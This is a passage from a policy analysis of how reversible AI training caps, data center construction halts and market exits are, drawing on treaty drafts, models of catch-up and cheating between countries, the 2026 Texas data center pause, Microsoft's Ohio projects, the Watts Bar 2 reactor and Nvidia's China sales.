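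To enforce these limits, the coalition has to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities open to inspection. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onward, and the Executive Council could limit yearly production so that no country stockpiles chips for a sudden breakout.

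Scher and colleagues estimate that if the coalition scrapped existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild and return to developing advanced AI, which would give others ample time to intervene. Their draft agreement instead keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing models. This leaves most of the hardware ready for a restart, and they accepted that a country breaking the agreement could move faster as a result.

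Verifying a cap on training could make it harder to return the hardware to large training runs later. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that most technical methods still need years of research, though inspectors with physical access can often verify compliance instead. One method they favor is limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. Chips in a group of 128, for example, could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with chips outside the group, which is enough to answer users' questions but not to join a large training run. When the cap ended, operators would have to reconnect the groups at every site.

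Other methods would give foreign governments some control over the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor attached to each chip, in an enclosure that could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. The 2025 draft lists remote deactivation as one option, which would let the Executive Council disable chips whose use it cannot verify. If a country left such an agreement against the others' wishes, its data centers might stop working.

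### Whether the cap also restricts research

A cap that limits only computation lets researchers look for better algorithms and data, and test them in runs below the limit. Finke assumes a cap of this kind and expects models to keep improving under it. Staff would stay in practice at most of their work, so they would keep most of their tacit know-how and lose only their experience of very large runs.

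A fixed cap also becomes weaker each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three annually. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve in five years what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. To hold ability constant, the coalition would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, taking it from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a gain equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

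The draft therefore also restricts research. It would stop work on more capable general models, and runs that need approval could use only techniques on an official list. Governments would check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

The know-how would also be easy to lose because so few people have it. Companies could still run existing models and build specialized systems such as self-driving cars, so some skills would survive, as they did at the American weapons laboratories after testing stopped. But nobody would design new general models, and the people who know how would take other jobs or retire without training successors. Scher and colleagues expect the halt might have to last decades.

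Benkard estimated that 96 percent of Lockheed's know-how survived each month. At that rate, about 9 percent of the know-how discussed here would be left after five years. If 99 percent survived each month, 55 percent would be left. Both figures are extrapolations of a monthly rate far beyond the periods anyone has studied.

Negotiators have to trade the strength of the cap against one kind of reversibility, how readily laboratories can return to large runs. If research stays unrestricted, laboratories keep most of the skills they need to return, but the cap restrains them less each year. Restricting research keeps the cap effective for longer but slows the return to large runs.

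### Who has to agree before the cap rises

Finke distinguishes two kinds of condition for loosening a cap. A relaxation condition triggers an increase in the limit, possibly one of several. A termination condition ends the agreement for good. Termination is the extreme case of relaxation, since a high enough limit restrains nobody. A cap has an advantage over a complete ban because governments can raise it in steps and observe the effects of each increase.

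Older treaties offer little guidance on what should trigger an increase in the cap. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer, and found none that named criteria that would void the whole treaty once met. Their exit provisions mostly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. If a treaty has no exit provisions, international law generally lets it end only when every party consents.

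According to Finke, a good condition for relaxing a cap should reflect the real level of risk, even when companies that want the cap lifted try hard to satisfy it. It should also leave governments some control, be easy to verify and have worked before. These aims conflict. Anyone can check whether a date has passed, but its passing is no evidence that AI has become safe to develop. A panel of experts could judge safety better, but a government might refuse to be bound by its verdict.

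Finke's compromise is a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap, which would need the signatories' approval. If the signatories could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke also considers letting a designated subset of signatories decide, in case unanimity proves too hard to reach.

The 2025 draft keeps the cap where it is until both the United States and China accept a change, whereas a government that wants to end the cap in Finke's plan can refuse to renew it after five years. The draft's technical body can propose a higher limit, but either country can veto it. The body's director can also change a limit immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. This emergency power is far more likely to be used to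 lower a cap than to raise one.

A government may also want to leave the agreement early, on its own. Finke would allow this in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build a data center. The signatories would then need to be free of the cap in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction time for a very large data center is twelve months, but one frontier facility was built in about four, so Finke chose four. If every country that might build such a facility had joined, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

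Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. The 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required six months, its successor New START three months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 two years.

The calculation only works if the signatories discover the new site quickly. If they give notice on the day construction begins, they are free to train just as the newcomer finishes building. If discovery takes two months, the newcomer can start a run at the limit two months before the signatories may start a larger one. The signatories would still have more experience and probably more chips, so they could keep their lead despite a short delay. Finke acknowledges that construction may get faster, which would make even a four-month notice period too long.

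The notice period also sets a minimum for time to restore. With four months' notice, a restart that needs three months of preparation takes four months if the country may rehire staff and reconnect chips during the notice period, and seven if inspectors forbid preparation until the notice expires. Finke's proposal does not specify whether preparation is allowed during the notice period, and a treaty text would have to.

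### How much lost time a laboratory makes up

So far we have assumed that a one-year halt delays later milestones by a year. The economist Gan (2026) shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the delay can be shorter if computing power keeps growing while research makes no progress.

In Gan's model, a laboratory reaches each milestone after a fixed amount of research, however it spreads that research over time. Its research capacity, the amount of research it can do in a month with a given AI model, grows at a constant rate γ per month. Computing power doubles every six months, but quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research because of diminishing returns. Capacity therefore doubles every year, and γ is ln 2/12, or about 0.058.

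With capacity growing at this rate, the research done between month 0 and month *t* is proportional to exp(γ*t*) − 1. Let *t*₀ be the month in which the laboratory would reach a milestone without a pause. Suppose that it stops in month *z*, before the milestone, and resumes δ months later. It forgoes research proportional to exp(γ(*z* + δ)) − exp(γ*z*), and it has to make up exactly that amount before it gets there. The new arrival month *t*ₚ therefore satisfies

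exp(γ*t*ₚ) = exp(γ*t*₀) + exp(γ*z*)(exp(γδ) − 1)

A 12-month pause starting at month 0 has *z* = 0 and δ = 12. Since capacity doubles in a year, exp(12γ) is 2 and the last term is 1. For a milestone due at month 12, the right-hand side is 2 + 1 = 3, so the milestone arrives at month 19.0. For one due at month 18, it is 2.83 + 1 = 3.83, so the milestone arrives at month 23.2. The pause delays these milestones by 7.0 and 5.2 months. The laboratory resumes with twice its old capacity, so it completes the first year's research in seven months.

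A cap that slows research sets a laboratory back less than one that stops it. If the laboratory kept a quarter of its usual research computing during those 12 months, it would work at half speed and lose half as much research as under a full stop. The milestone due at month 18 would then arrive at month 20.8. Even this estimate is only a rough guide to a cap on single runs, because a laboratory under such a cap could still use all its chips for many smaller runs.

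The result depends heavily on the chips arriving on schedule. Gan assumes that computing power will keep growing. But investors might buy fewer chips for a laboratory that cannot use them for research, and the 2025 draft would let governments limit chip production. If computing power did not grow during the pause, the laboratory would resume where it left off, and every later milestone would be delayed by the full 12 months.

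Gan also assumes that time to restore is zero, meaning that the laboratory returns to full-speed research on the day the pause ends, with its know-how intact. If the restart took four months, the effective pause would be 16 months, and the milestone due at month 18 would arrive at month 25.4 instead of 23.2. Growth in computing power also makes up for part of a slow restart, but it can't make up for staff forgetting how to use that power.

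### The risk of catching up too fast

A laboratory making up lost time after the 12-month pause in the example passes the earliest milestones at twice its old speed and the one due at month 18 about 35 percent faster. Many people who worry about AI consider this faster pace a danger in itself. Gan reports a warning from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, that computing power left unused under an international agreement could cause a very rapid advance once the agreement ended. Such a reserve is usually called a compute overhang.

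Whether the overhang is dangerous depends on the source of the risk. Gan distinguishes the risk of keeping a model of a given ability in use, which accumulates each month, from the risk of each step to a stronger model. Passing quickly through the later stages reduces the time spent with dangerous models. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety researchers learn nothing during it. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the probability, because the laboratory spends the year with a more dangerous model.

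This favorable result assumes that the monthly risk from taking steps rises only in proportion to speed, so that going twice as fast for half as long is no riskier. It may well be riskier, because staff with half the time to examine each new model could miss more, and outsiders would have less time to adapt. Gan accepts that fast catch-up could add risk in that case.

Governments could avoid the rush by limiting how much research resumes. In Gan's model, computing power quadruples during the year, so a laboratory that once needed half of its chips for research could repeat its old path with an eighth of them. Every milestone would then arrive exactly 12 months late. Finke's series of gradual increases could also avoid the rush if each step is small. The safer way to lift a cap is therefore slower than the technology would allow, and a government that fears a rival may be unwilling to wait.

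### Restoration time and a rival's catch-up time

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that rival to the model. A leading country halts while another, six months behind, continues. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by adopting what the leader has already found. Gan takes the AI Futures Project's judgment that the follower would need 12 months to catch up and chooses the model's settings to match, so the 12 months is an input rather than a finding.

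In the model, catching up might take longer than six months because the follower relies on copying. At first it gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas, but it has less left to copy as it nears a leader that has stopped. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader and didn't need to copy would catch up in 4.4 months, less than its six-month lag, because computing power has grown since the leader covered the same ground.

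A leader learns little from its time to restore unless it compares that with the time a follower needs to catch up. Suppose the leader needs five months to notice that a follower is advancing and three more to restart its own work. If the follower needs 12 months to catch up, the leader resumes work four months before losing its lead. If the follower needs only 4.4 months, it overtakes the leader before the leader has noticed the advance.

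The longer a mutual pause lasts, the less time the leader has to respond to cheating, even if both sides have honored the pause until then. Neither country's models improve, but chips accumulate, so a follower that cheated later could catch up faster. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. A leader that needs eight months to notice the cheating and restart could still respond in time after one year, but not after two.

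Gan uses this shrinking interval to estimate how long both countries would want to keep an agreement. Monitoring deters cheating if it is likely enough to catch a cheater while the other country can still respond. The response window, *w*, is the follower's catch-up time minus the leader's restart time. The countries need at least ξ/*w* detections per month on average, where ξ measures how much more tempting cheating is than cooperating. Each country will pay for at most (*C* − *R*)/η units of monitoring, where *C* is the value of cooperating, *R* is the value of an open race and η is the cost of each unit.

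Gan sets *C* at 2.5, *R* at 1, η at 27 and the value of cheating successfully at 3.2. The temptation ξ is then ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, and the highest detection rate either country will accept is 1.5/27, or 0.056 detections per month. Dividing ξ by this rate gives a minimum window of 6.9 months. With an instant restart, the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9, the last point at which the agreement is worth keeping for both countries.

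Gan's results for slower restarts show how directly reversibility affects the agreement:

| Leader's restart time | Last supportable month, monitoring at half cost | At the example's cost | At double cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 18.9 | Never |
| 1 month | 30.6 | 14.8 | Never |
| 2 months | 25.4 | 10.9 | Never |

At the example's cost, each month of restart time shortens the agreement's life by about four months. If the leader needed more than 5.1 months to restart, the window would be too short from the first day. This supports Jonathan Schell's argument about nuclear weapons, that a shared ability to rebuild deters cheating. Each side has a reason to want the other to restart quickly if needed, as long as it can do the same itself.

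By the same reasoning, restricting research can put a country that obeys at a disadvantage, because it loses practice and takes longer to restart while a country that cheats keeps its secret team in practice. Notice periods could cause similar trouble. If Finke's four-month notice period also applied to a country responding to another's violation, the agreement would, on Gan's numbers, become unsupportable after roughly the fourth month. A treaty should therefore let a country respond to a proven violation without waiting.

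The exact dates deserve little weight because Gan says the national values and the cost of monitoring are illustrative, and the results change considerably with other inputs. If a cheating leader also gains from accumulated chips and needs only a year's progress to secure a decisive advantage, the limit falls from month 18.9 to month 12.4. If both countries also commit to matching safety research, it rises to month 25.5.

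A more basic assumption is that being overtaken, even temporarily, is a strategic loss. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the start of a 36-month pause and passes the halted leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. If only the final milestone matters, the follower gains nothing by cheating, and the leader can tolerate a slower restart.

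A leader must be willing as well as able to restart. When Gan uses the scenario's own high risk estimates, which give an open race an 80 percent chance of ending in disaster, the leader at first prefers to stay halted even after catching a cheater. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

### A self-imposed cap and a treaty cap

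A laboratory can also cap its own training runs without a treaty. The table compares such a cap with two versions of a treaty cap. The entries are judgments, and for the treaties the time is measured from when one country decides it wants the cap lifted.

| Cap | Time to restore | Cost to restore | Third parties that can refuse | Tacit capacity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-imposed by a laboratory, one year, research free | Days to weeks | Mostly staff time | None, unless it has bound itself to a regulator | Nearly all; less for the largest runs |
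| Treaty, five years, research free | Four months or more by withdrawal; no upper limit if others must consent | Reconnecting chips and removing monitoring equipment | Other signatories | Most; little recent practice with the largest runs |
| Treaty, five years, research restricted | As above, plus time to rebuild teams, possibly years | As above, plus rehiring and retraining | Other signatories | Perhaps a tenth to a half |

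A treaty gives rivals more assurance than a laboratory's own cap, but it takes longer to reverse, mostly because other governments must consent, and money cannot reliably speed that up. If the parties raised the limit for everyone at once, no country would have to choose between waiting for the others and withdrawing on its own. Raising the limit would also remove the main legal obstacle, but it would not restore lost skills, so a country that had restricted research for five years could get permission to train long before it had the people to do it well.

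## Halting data center construction

After a cap on training is lifted, existing data centers and their chips can be used for large runs again. A halt to construction keeps new data centers from opening and, if it lasts, prevents the growth in computing power that would help a laboratory make up lost time after a cap. To resume building, a developer needs a grid connection, permits, contractors and chips, nearly all of which come from other organizations. How much the developer can lose during a halt depends on whether it hasn't started construction, is partway through or has finished.

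Two recent American halts, one by Texas and one by Microsoft, mostly affected projects at the earliest of these stages. Texas was worried about its power grid and water, and Microsoft was revising its investment plans. Neither aimed to restrain AI, but a developer that stopped out of caution would have to take much the same steps to resume.

### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to join the Texas grid and told regulators not to let any more proceed until the audit was done. The order went to ERCOT, which operates the grid in most of the state, and to the Public Utility Commission, which oversees ERCOT. Requests to connect had reached about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Each project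 had to disclose its tax breaks, power and water needs, effects on neighbors, and owners. Only 28 of 377 companies had answered an earlier state survey on water and power, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*.

The pause had wide exemptions. According to Linklaters, data centers already in operation could continue, and the order did not cover sites outside ERCOT's territory, such as those in El Paso, or sites that supply their own power. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, describes Chevron's plan for a gas plant in West Texas that would supply Microsoft without a grid connection from 2028. Work also continued at the Stargate campus in Abilene, where Oracle said in September that six of eight buildings were complete.

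For projects that did need the grid, the pause interrupted Batch Zero, a study in which ERCOT was about to sort the first 250 to 300 large projects by whether they were ready to connect, needed more study or had to wait for a later round. ERCOT missed its August 7 deadline for sorting them. On August 20 the commission approved a modified schedule, and Pillsbury reports that ERCOT expected to classify projects conditionally while it checked them. A project would lose its place in the batch if its developer ignored the questions or gave materially false answers.

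Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) concludes that the order was not a moratorium on data center development. In its August 10 request, ERCOT did not ask to move the April 9, 2027 date for the study's results, though it said it might have to later. If that date holds, a project that keeps its place could lose four months partway through the process without finishing the process any later.

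Abbott added a second freeze on September 21, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until ERCOT "completes its review". The agency regulates air pollution and construction stormwater, so this freeze could also stop projects with their own gas plants. Some permits still went through at first, but the agency suspended them and shut down its electronic filing system after environmental groups noticed, according to KETR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

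The second freeze was quick to lift. La Nación's *Antes de que asuma Hinojosa* reports that the governor's office told the agency on Friday, November 13, that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and that the agency resumed normal reviews the following Monday. Within days the agency had issued an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data center. ERCOT had not yet written its report, so Abbott's office had accepted less than his letter requested. As with the laboratories' training pauses, the party that set the condition was able to relax it.

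In early December, environmental permits were moving again, but grid approvals still depended on the audit, which was unfinished on December 3. ERCOT had answers from 95 percent of the projects and planned to finish by December 10 and present its findings on December 17, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Some accounts treated the resumption of environmental permits as the end of the whole pause. Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* did so in its headline, and FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reported that the audit was complete.

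The reopening may also be brief. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on January 19. She has pledged an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature passes new protections (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). Nancy Sims, a political scientist at the University of Houston cited by La Nación, expects a moratorium to apply only to new data centers, since the state could not freeze projects already under construction. If developers believe this, the threat of a halt gives them a reason to break ground before January 19, which would speed up construction.

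Analysts at BloombergNEF estimated that the grid pause could cost data centers up to $8 billion in revenue by early 2027, Utility Dive reports. They assumed that AI computing earns $1.76 billion per gigawatt per month and that 60 percent of the delayed capacity is for AI. They expected about 1.2 gigawatts to open in Texas over the year to March 2027. The AI share of that would be 0.72 gigawatts, which would take about six months to earn $8 billion. The $8 billion estimate is probably too high, because a site due to open by then would usually have had its grid approval before August. More than 70 percent of the Texas capacity that BloombergNEF tracks is at an early stage, where a few months' delay costs little.

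### Microsoft's paused projects

In October 2024 Microsoft announced that it would spend $1 billion on three data center sites in New Albany, Hebron and Heath, in Licking County, Ohio. In April 2025 it said it was "slowing or pausing" some early-stage projects, including all three (Fortune, 2025). Development was due to begin at New Albany and Hebron in summer 2025 and at Heath in 2026 (Industrial Info Resources, 2025). Microsoft had already hired Ames Construction for a $420 million first project at New Albany.

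Microsoft gave up very little that it would need later. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Microsoft Pulls Away from Data Center Plans in Ohio* (2025) reports that the company kept the land, arranged for farming on two of the sites and honored its agreements to pay for road and utility work. Ames was still preparing the New Albany site that winter. Microsoft's *New Albany datacenter construction update* describes leveling the ground and sowing seed to stabilize the soil, which protects the site even if nothing is built there.

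Data center construction does not appear to have resumed at any of the three Ohio projects. In June 2026, a county fact sheet from Microsoft (2026) still listed data center construction jobs there as a future benefit. The company evidently has not given up on Ohio, but after 14 months it had not announced a restart date.

Microsoft resumed sooner in Wisconsin. ENR's *Microsoft Hits Pause Button on $1B in Data Centers in Ohio* notes that the company had paused parts of a $3.3 billion site there a few months before the Ohio announcement. Microsoft wanted to review how changes in technology affected the design, but it kept building the first phase. In September 2025 it announced that the first data center would open in early 2026 and that it would spend another $4 billion on a second. It also promised to pay in advance for the electrical infrastructure it would use. Because work on the first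 phase had never stopped, Microsoft already had builders, roads and power lines at the site when it decided to expand.

The terms for buying power can change while a site is idle. When Microsoft paused in Ohio, the utility AEP Ohio was seeking stricter conditions for data centers. State regulators approved a version of them in July 2025. A large new data center must now pay for at least 85 percent of the power it has reserved, for up to 12 years, even if it uses less. A developer that signs such a contract and then halts will still have to pay for much of the power it reserved.

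### Why the way back runs through others

A grid has limited spare capacity, and each large customer that connects uses some of it. If a project drops out of a study, the operator can offer its share of that capacity to the next project. When the developer comes back, engineers have to study its project again on a fuller grid, which may by then need new lines. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that 1,800 projects are waiting in Texas, so a developer disqualified from Batch Zero would be one of many in a later round.

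A developer that stops voluntarily may find it hard to keep its place in the queue for a grid connection. Pillsbury expects ERCOT to ask for proof that a project is going ahead, such as contracts, purchase commitments and financial documents. Grid operators have good reason to ask, since developers often file duplicate requests for projects they may never build. But a laboratory that suspended a project out of caution would look much like a speculator. It could keep paying for equipment and contracts to prove it was serious, which would make the halt more expensive.

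**Power contracts.** A power company that has reserved output for one data center can sell it to another if the first customer leaves. Troutman Pepper Locke advises companies with commitments tied to Texas grid dates to check their contract terms on changes in law, events beyond their control and termination. These terms matter more in a voluntary halt, because a developer that chose to stop generally can't claim that the delay was beyond its control, while one stopped by the governor may be able to.

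Permits often expire if construction doesn't progress. Under federal rules, a permit for a major new source of air pollution generally lapses if construction stops for 18 months or more. A data center with a large gas plant could resume under its old permit after 17 months but might need a new one after 19. By then, the rules may be stricter, or neighbors may have organized against the project.

When construction halts, builders move on to other sites, and the developer has to outbid someone else to get them back. A developer that recalls a large crew a year later may also have to pay much more to house it. In Abilene, where thousands of people came to work on Stargate, average rents rose nearly 50 percent in a year, to almost $2,600 a month, according to figures that Kern cites.

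**Chips and electrical equipment.** Manufacturers of chips, transformers and gas turbines sell much of their output in advance. If a developer cancels an order, the next buyer can take it, and the developer has to join the back of the queue to order again. Losing a chip order may do less harm than losing a turbine order, because the developer would probably want newer chips by the time it resumed construction.

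One developer's halt may not reduce the total amount of AI computing, because competitors may take its places in line for chips and turbines and open their own data centers sooner. In a national halt, no domestic competitor could take those places, but chip and turbine makers could still sell to customers abroad.

### How fast a new site can open

Epoch AI's construction times, which Finke used to set a treaty's notice period, also give a minimum for starting again from bare ground. The fastest buildout so far took about four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt site would take about 12. The four-month case is probably xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which the company says it built in 122 days, though it installed the chips in an empty factory rather than building from bare ground. Both figures also assume that the developer has already secured power, permits and chips.

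Whether a halt in construction delays a data center's opening depends on which step of the project takes longest. Suppose a developer can build a site in 12 months but must wait 30 months for its grid connection. If construction is halted for the first year, the developer can build during the second and still finish six months before the power arrives. The halt does not delay the opening, provided the developer keeps its place in the connection queue.

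If the project loses its place in the grid queue and a new connection takes 48 months, the site opens 48 months after the developer resumes, two and a half years later than planned. Building the site in four months instead of 12 would not open it any sooner. Protecting the grid connection is therefore usually worth more than keeping a construction crew when a halt comes before groundbreaking.

### A reactor finished after thirty years

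No AI developer seems to have left a large data center half built for years and then completed it. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, did this with a nuclear reactor. It began building Watts Bar 2 in 1973 and stopped in 1985, when the reactor was about 80 percent complete by its own estimate. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than TVA expected, and federal regulators had found weaknesses in its nuclear program.

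In August 2007 TVA's board decided to finish the reactor. A study at the time judged it to be effectively 60 percent complete, with $1.7 billion already invested, and estimated that completing it would take five years and another $2.5 billion. Completion actually cost $4.7 billion, according to *First new U.S. nuclear reactor in almost two decades set to begin operating* (US Energy Information Administration, 2016), so TVA had underestimated the cost by almost half. The reactor began commercial operation in October 2016, thirty-one years after the suspension, but the time to restore, counted from the board's decision, was nine years.

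When TVA raised its estimate in 2012, it blamed much of the overrun on planning and management. The original estimate had understated the work, construction had started before the engineering was far enough along, and supervision had been weak. These problems could easily recur at a half-built data center. Workers who return to an old structure have to identify and test what is there and remove what no longer works before they can add anything, and nobody can be sure how much of this work there will be until they open up the structure.

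TVA had also taken parts from Watts Bar 2 for its other reactors. A data center developer would be even more tempted to do this, since an idle generator or transformer at one site may be exactly what another needs. Moving it is often sensible, but it leaves the halted site less complete than its owner's records indicate.

A halted data center would become obsolete faster than a halted reactor. TVA had to replace controls designed in the 1970s, but it could still use the reactor's basic design. AI chips have moved from air cooling to liquid cooling within a few years, and a single cabinet can now draw more than 100 kilowatts. A hall designed for air-cooled chips may need new pipes, pumps and electrical equipment after a halt of only two or three years. Microsoft wanted to review this kind of change in Wisconsin.

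Other causes are specific to nuclear power. TVA had to show regulators, with detailed records, that decades-old concrete, cables and welds met nuclear quality standards. It needed an operating license before it could load fuel, and after the 2011 Fukushima accident it also had to add equipment to withstand a long loss of power. Data centers have no equivalent licensing process. New rules on water, noise or backup power could still force an owner to alter a half-finished building, but probably at much lower cost.

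The overrun can't be divided neatly between the two groups of causes, so we can't use Watts Bar 2 to calculate a percentage to add to a data center's budget. It is also an unusually successful case. TVA suspended its two Bellefonte reactors in Alabama in 1988, spent more money on them over the following decades and never finished either one.

### Mothballing or abandoning a site

An owner that halts a project can mothball it, paying to maintain it so that work can resume, or abandon it and rebuild from nothing if it wants the capacity again. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck analyze this choice in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), using oil tankers as an example. When freight rates fall, a shipowner can keep sailing at a loss, lay up the ship or scrap it. Laying it up saves most of the operating cost, but the owner has to pay for maintenance and pay again to return the ship to service.

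Dixit and Pindyck show that the owner should not mothball a ship as soon as it loses money, or scrap it as soon as its prospects look poor, because rates may recover and each step gives up something that would be costly to get back. Mothballing is worthwhile only if upkeep is cheap enough and reactivation costs sufficiently less than a new ship. Otherwise the owner should scrap the ship without mothballing it first.

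A simplified version for a data center fixes the length of the halt in advance. Let *M* be the yearly upkeep, *d* the length of the halt in years, *r* the discount rate and *p* the chance that the owner restarts. Rebuilding from nothing costs *K*, and restarting the mothballed site costs *R*. Mothballing pays if

*M*(1 − exp(−*rd*))/*r* < *p*(*K* − *R*)exp(−*rd*)

The left side is the present value of the upkeep. The right side is what the owner expects to save by restarting instead of rebuilding, discounted because the saving comes only at the end of the halt.

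For a hypothetical site with *K* = $10 billion, *R* = $1 billion, *p* = 0.5, *d* = 2 and *r* = 0.08, the expected saving is 0.5 × $9 billion, or $4.5 billion, which is worth $3.83 billion today. Paying $1 a year for two years costs $1.85 in present value, so the owner should pay at most 3.83/1.85, or about $2.1 billion a year, for upkeep. Guards, insurance, maintenance and reserved power would probably cost far less than that.

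The limit falls quickly as the halt gets longer. It is about $730 million a year for a five-year halt and $290 million for a ten-year one, because the owner pays for longer and waits longer for the saving. If the chance of restarting is only 20 percent, the limit for a two-year halt drops from $2.1 billion to $830 million. The restart cost matters less in this example. If *R* turned out 88 percent higher than expected, as it did at Watts Bar 2, the two-year limit would still be about $1.9 billion.

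Chips change the result more. Suppose that $6 billion of the $10 billion is for chips that the owner would replace after two years anyway. Restarting then costs $7 billion instead of $1 billion, and the limit falls to about $690 million a year. The owner should sell the chips or move them to another site early, while they are still valuable, and mothball only the building and its grid connection.

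A site without buildings has little to mothball. If grading the land again would cost $50 million and restoring a maintained site $10 million, the spending limit is about $9 million a year with the other values unchanged. Renting fields to farmers and sowing seed, as Microsoft did in Ohio, fits comfortably within that limit. The grid connection could justify spending more, but its main value is the time it saves, which the formula leaves out unless the owner adds lost revenue to *K*.

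An owner can also mothball a site for a year, then abandon it if the halt looks unlikely to end. The formula leaves out this option, so it understates the value of mothballing, especially when news about the halt is likely to arrive soon. But *R* grows as equipment ages and crews disperse, so an owner that reviews the decision each year should re-estimate *R* each time.

### The profile by stage

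The entries in the table are judgments and assume that a developer voluntarily halts construction at a gigawatt site for one year. Times run from the decision to resume until the data center is ready to train models, so they include any remaining building work.

| Stage when the halt begins | Time to restore | Cost to restore | Third parties that can refuse | Tacit capacity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
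| Before ground is broken | About 12 months at best; several years if the grid place is lost | Small in dollars: new studies, permits and orders | Grid operator, power supplier, permit offices | Nearly all |
| During building | The remaining work plus several months; longer if permits lapse or parts are gone | Perhaps a tenth to a third of the money already spent | Permit offices, power supplier, contractors, equipment makers | Most; knowledge of the site leaves with the crews |
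| After completion | Days to weeks with chips and power in place; months if the owner moved the chips | A few percent of the outlay; more than half if the chips need replacing | Power supplier; chipmaker, if the owner needs new chips | Nearly all |

Leaving chips aside, a halt costs the most in the middle stage, because the owner has spent heavily but can't use what it has bought. A developer that expects to halt for a year or more would do better to finish a nearly complete building first, or to stop before it pours the foundations. Finishing the building makes the halt easier to reverse but weakens the restraint, since the owner could fill the building with chips within months.

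A state can reverse the legal part of its own halt much faster. Texas reopened its environmental permits over a weekend. But if the state measures restoration in megawatts under construction, it also has to wait for developers to return, and they may hesitate to spend billions in a state that has stopped them once and may do so again. The state can shorten that wait by extending permits and holding developers' places in the grid queue for as long as the halt lasts.

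## Leaving a market: Nvidia, Google and AI developers in China

A company that leaves a country's market keeps its products, staff and business elsewhere. To return, it needs the host government's consent and has to win back customers who have found another supplier. Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each given up part of the Chinese market since 2010, and Nvidia and Google have tried to get it back.

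American export controls forced Nvidia out of the Chinese market, and its chief executive lobbied for months to get back in. Because Nvidia did not leave as an act of restraint, its case is useful here only as evidence of what happens when a company tries to return.

### Nvidia's sales before and after the controls

*Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* (Shilov, 2025) puts Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong at $17.11 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, about 13 percent of its total. Nvidia's main AI chip for Chinese customers was the H20, which it had made weaker than its best chips to comply with American rules. Chinese companies reportedly spent more than $16 billion on H20s in the first three months of 2025, probably because they expected a ban.

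In April 2025 the US government began to require a license to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and sales there stopped. In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant licenses, which should have let the company return to the market after three months. But Nvidia sold only $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Torches AI Bubble Talk With Blowout Q3, Stock Pops After-Hours*. Large orders never came, which Nvidia blamed on geopolitics and growing competition in China, according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia prepares for exponential growth in AI inference*.

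President Trump then announced, in December 2025, that Nvidia could sell China a stronger chip, the H200. By May 2026 the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy it, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Yet on July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

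Sales rose in the following months. The table compares them with the earlier figures. Its numbers for 2026 come from *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Hopper is the chip generation that includes both the H20 and the H200.

| Period | Nvidia's sales in China | Share of its revenue |
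|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2025 | $17.1 billion, all products (about $4.3 billion a quarter) | 13% of the total |
| Quarter to October 2025 | $50 million, H20 only | 0.1% of the total |
| Quarter to July 2026 | Under $0.9 billion, H200 only | Under 1% of data center revenue |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion, licensed Hopper chips | 2% of the total |

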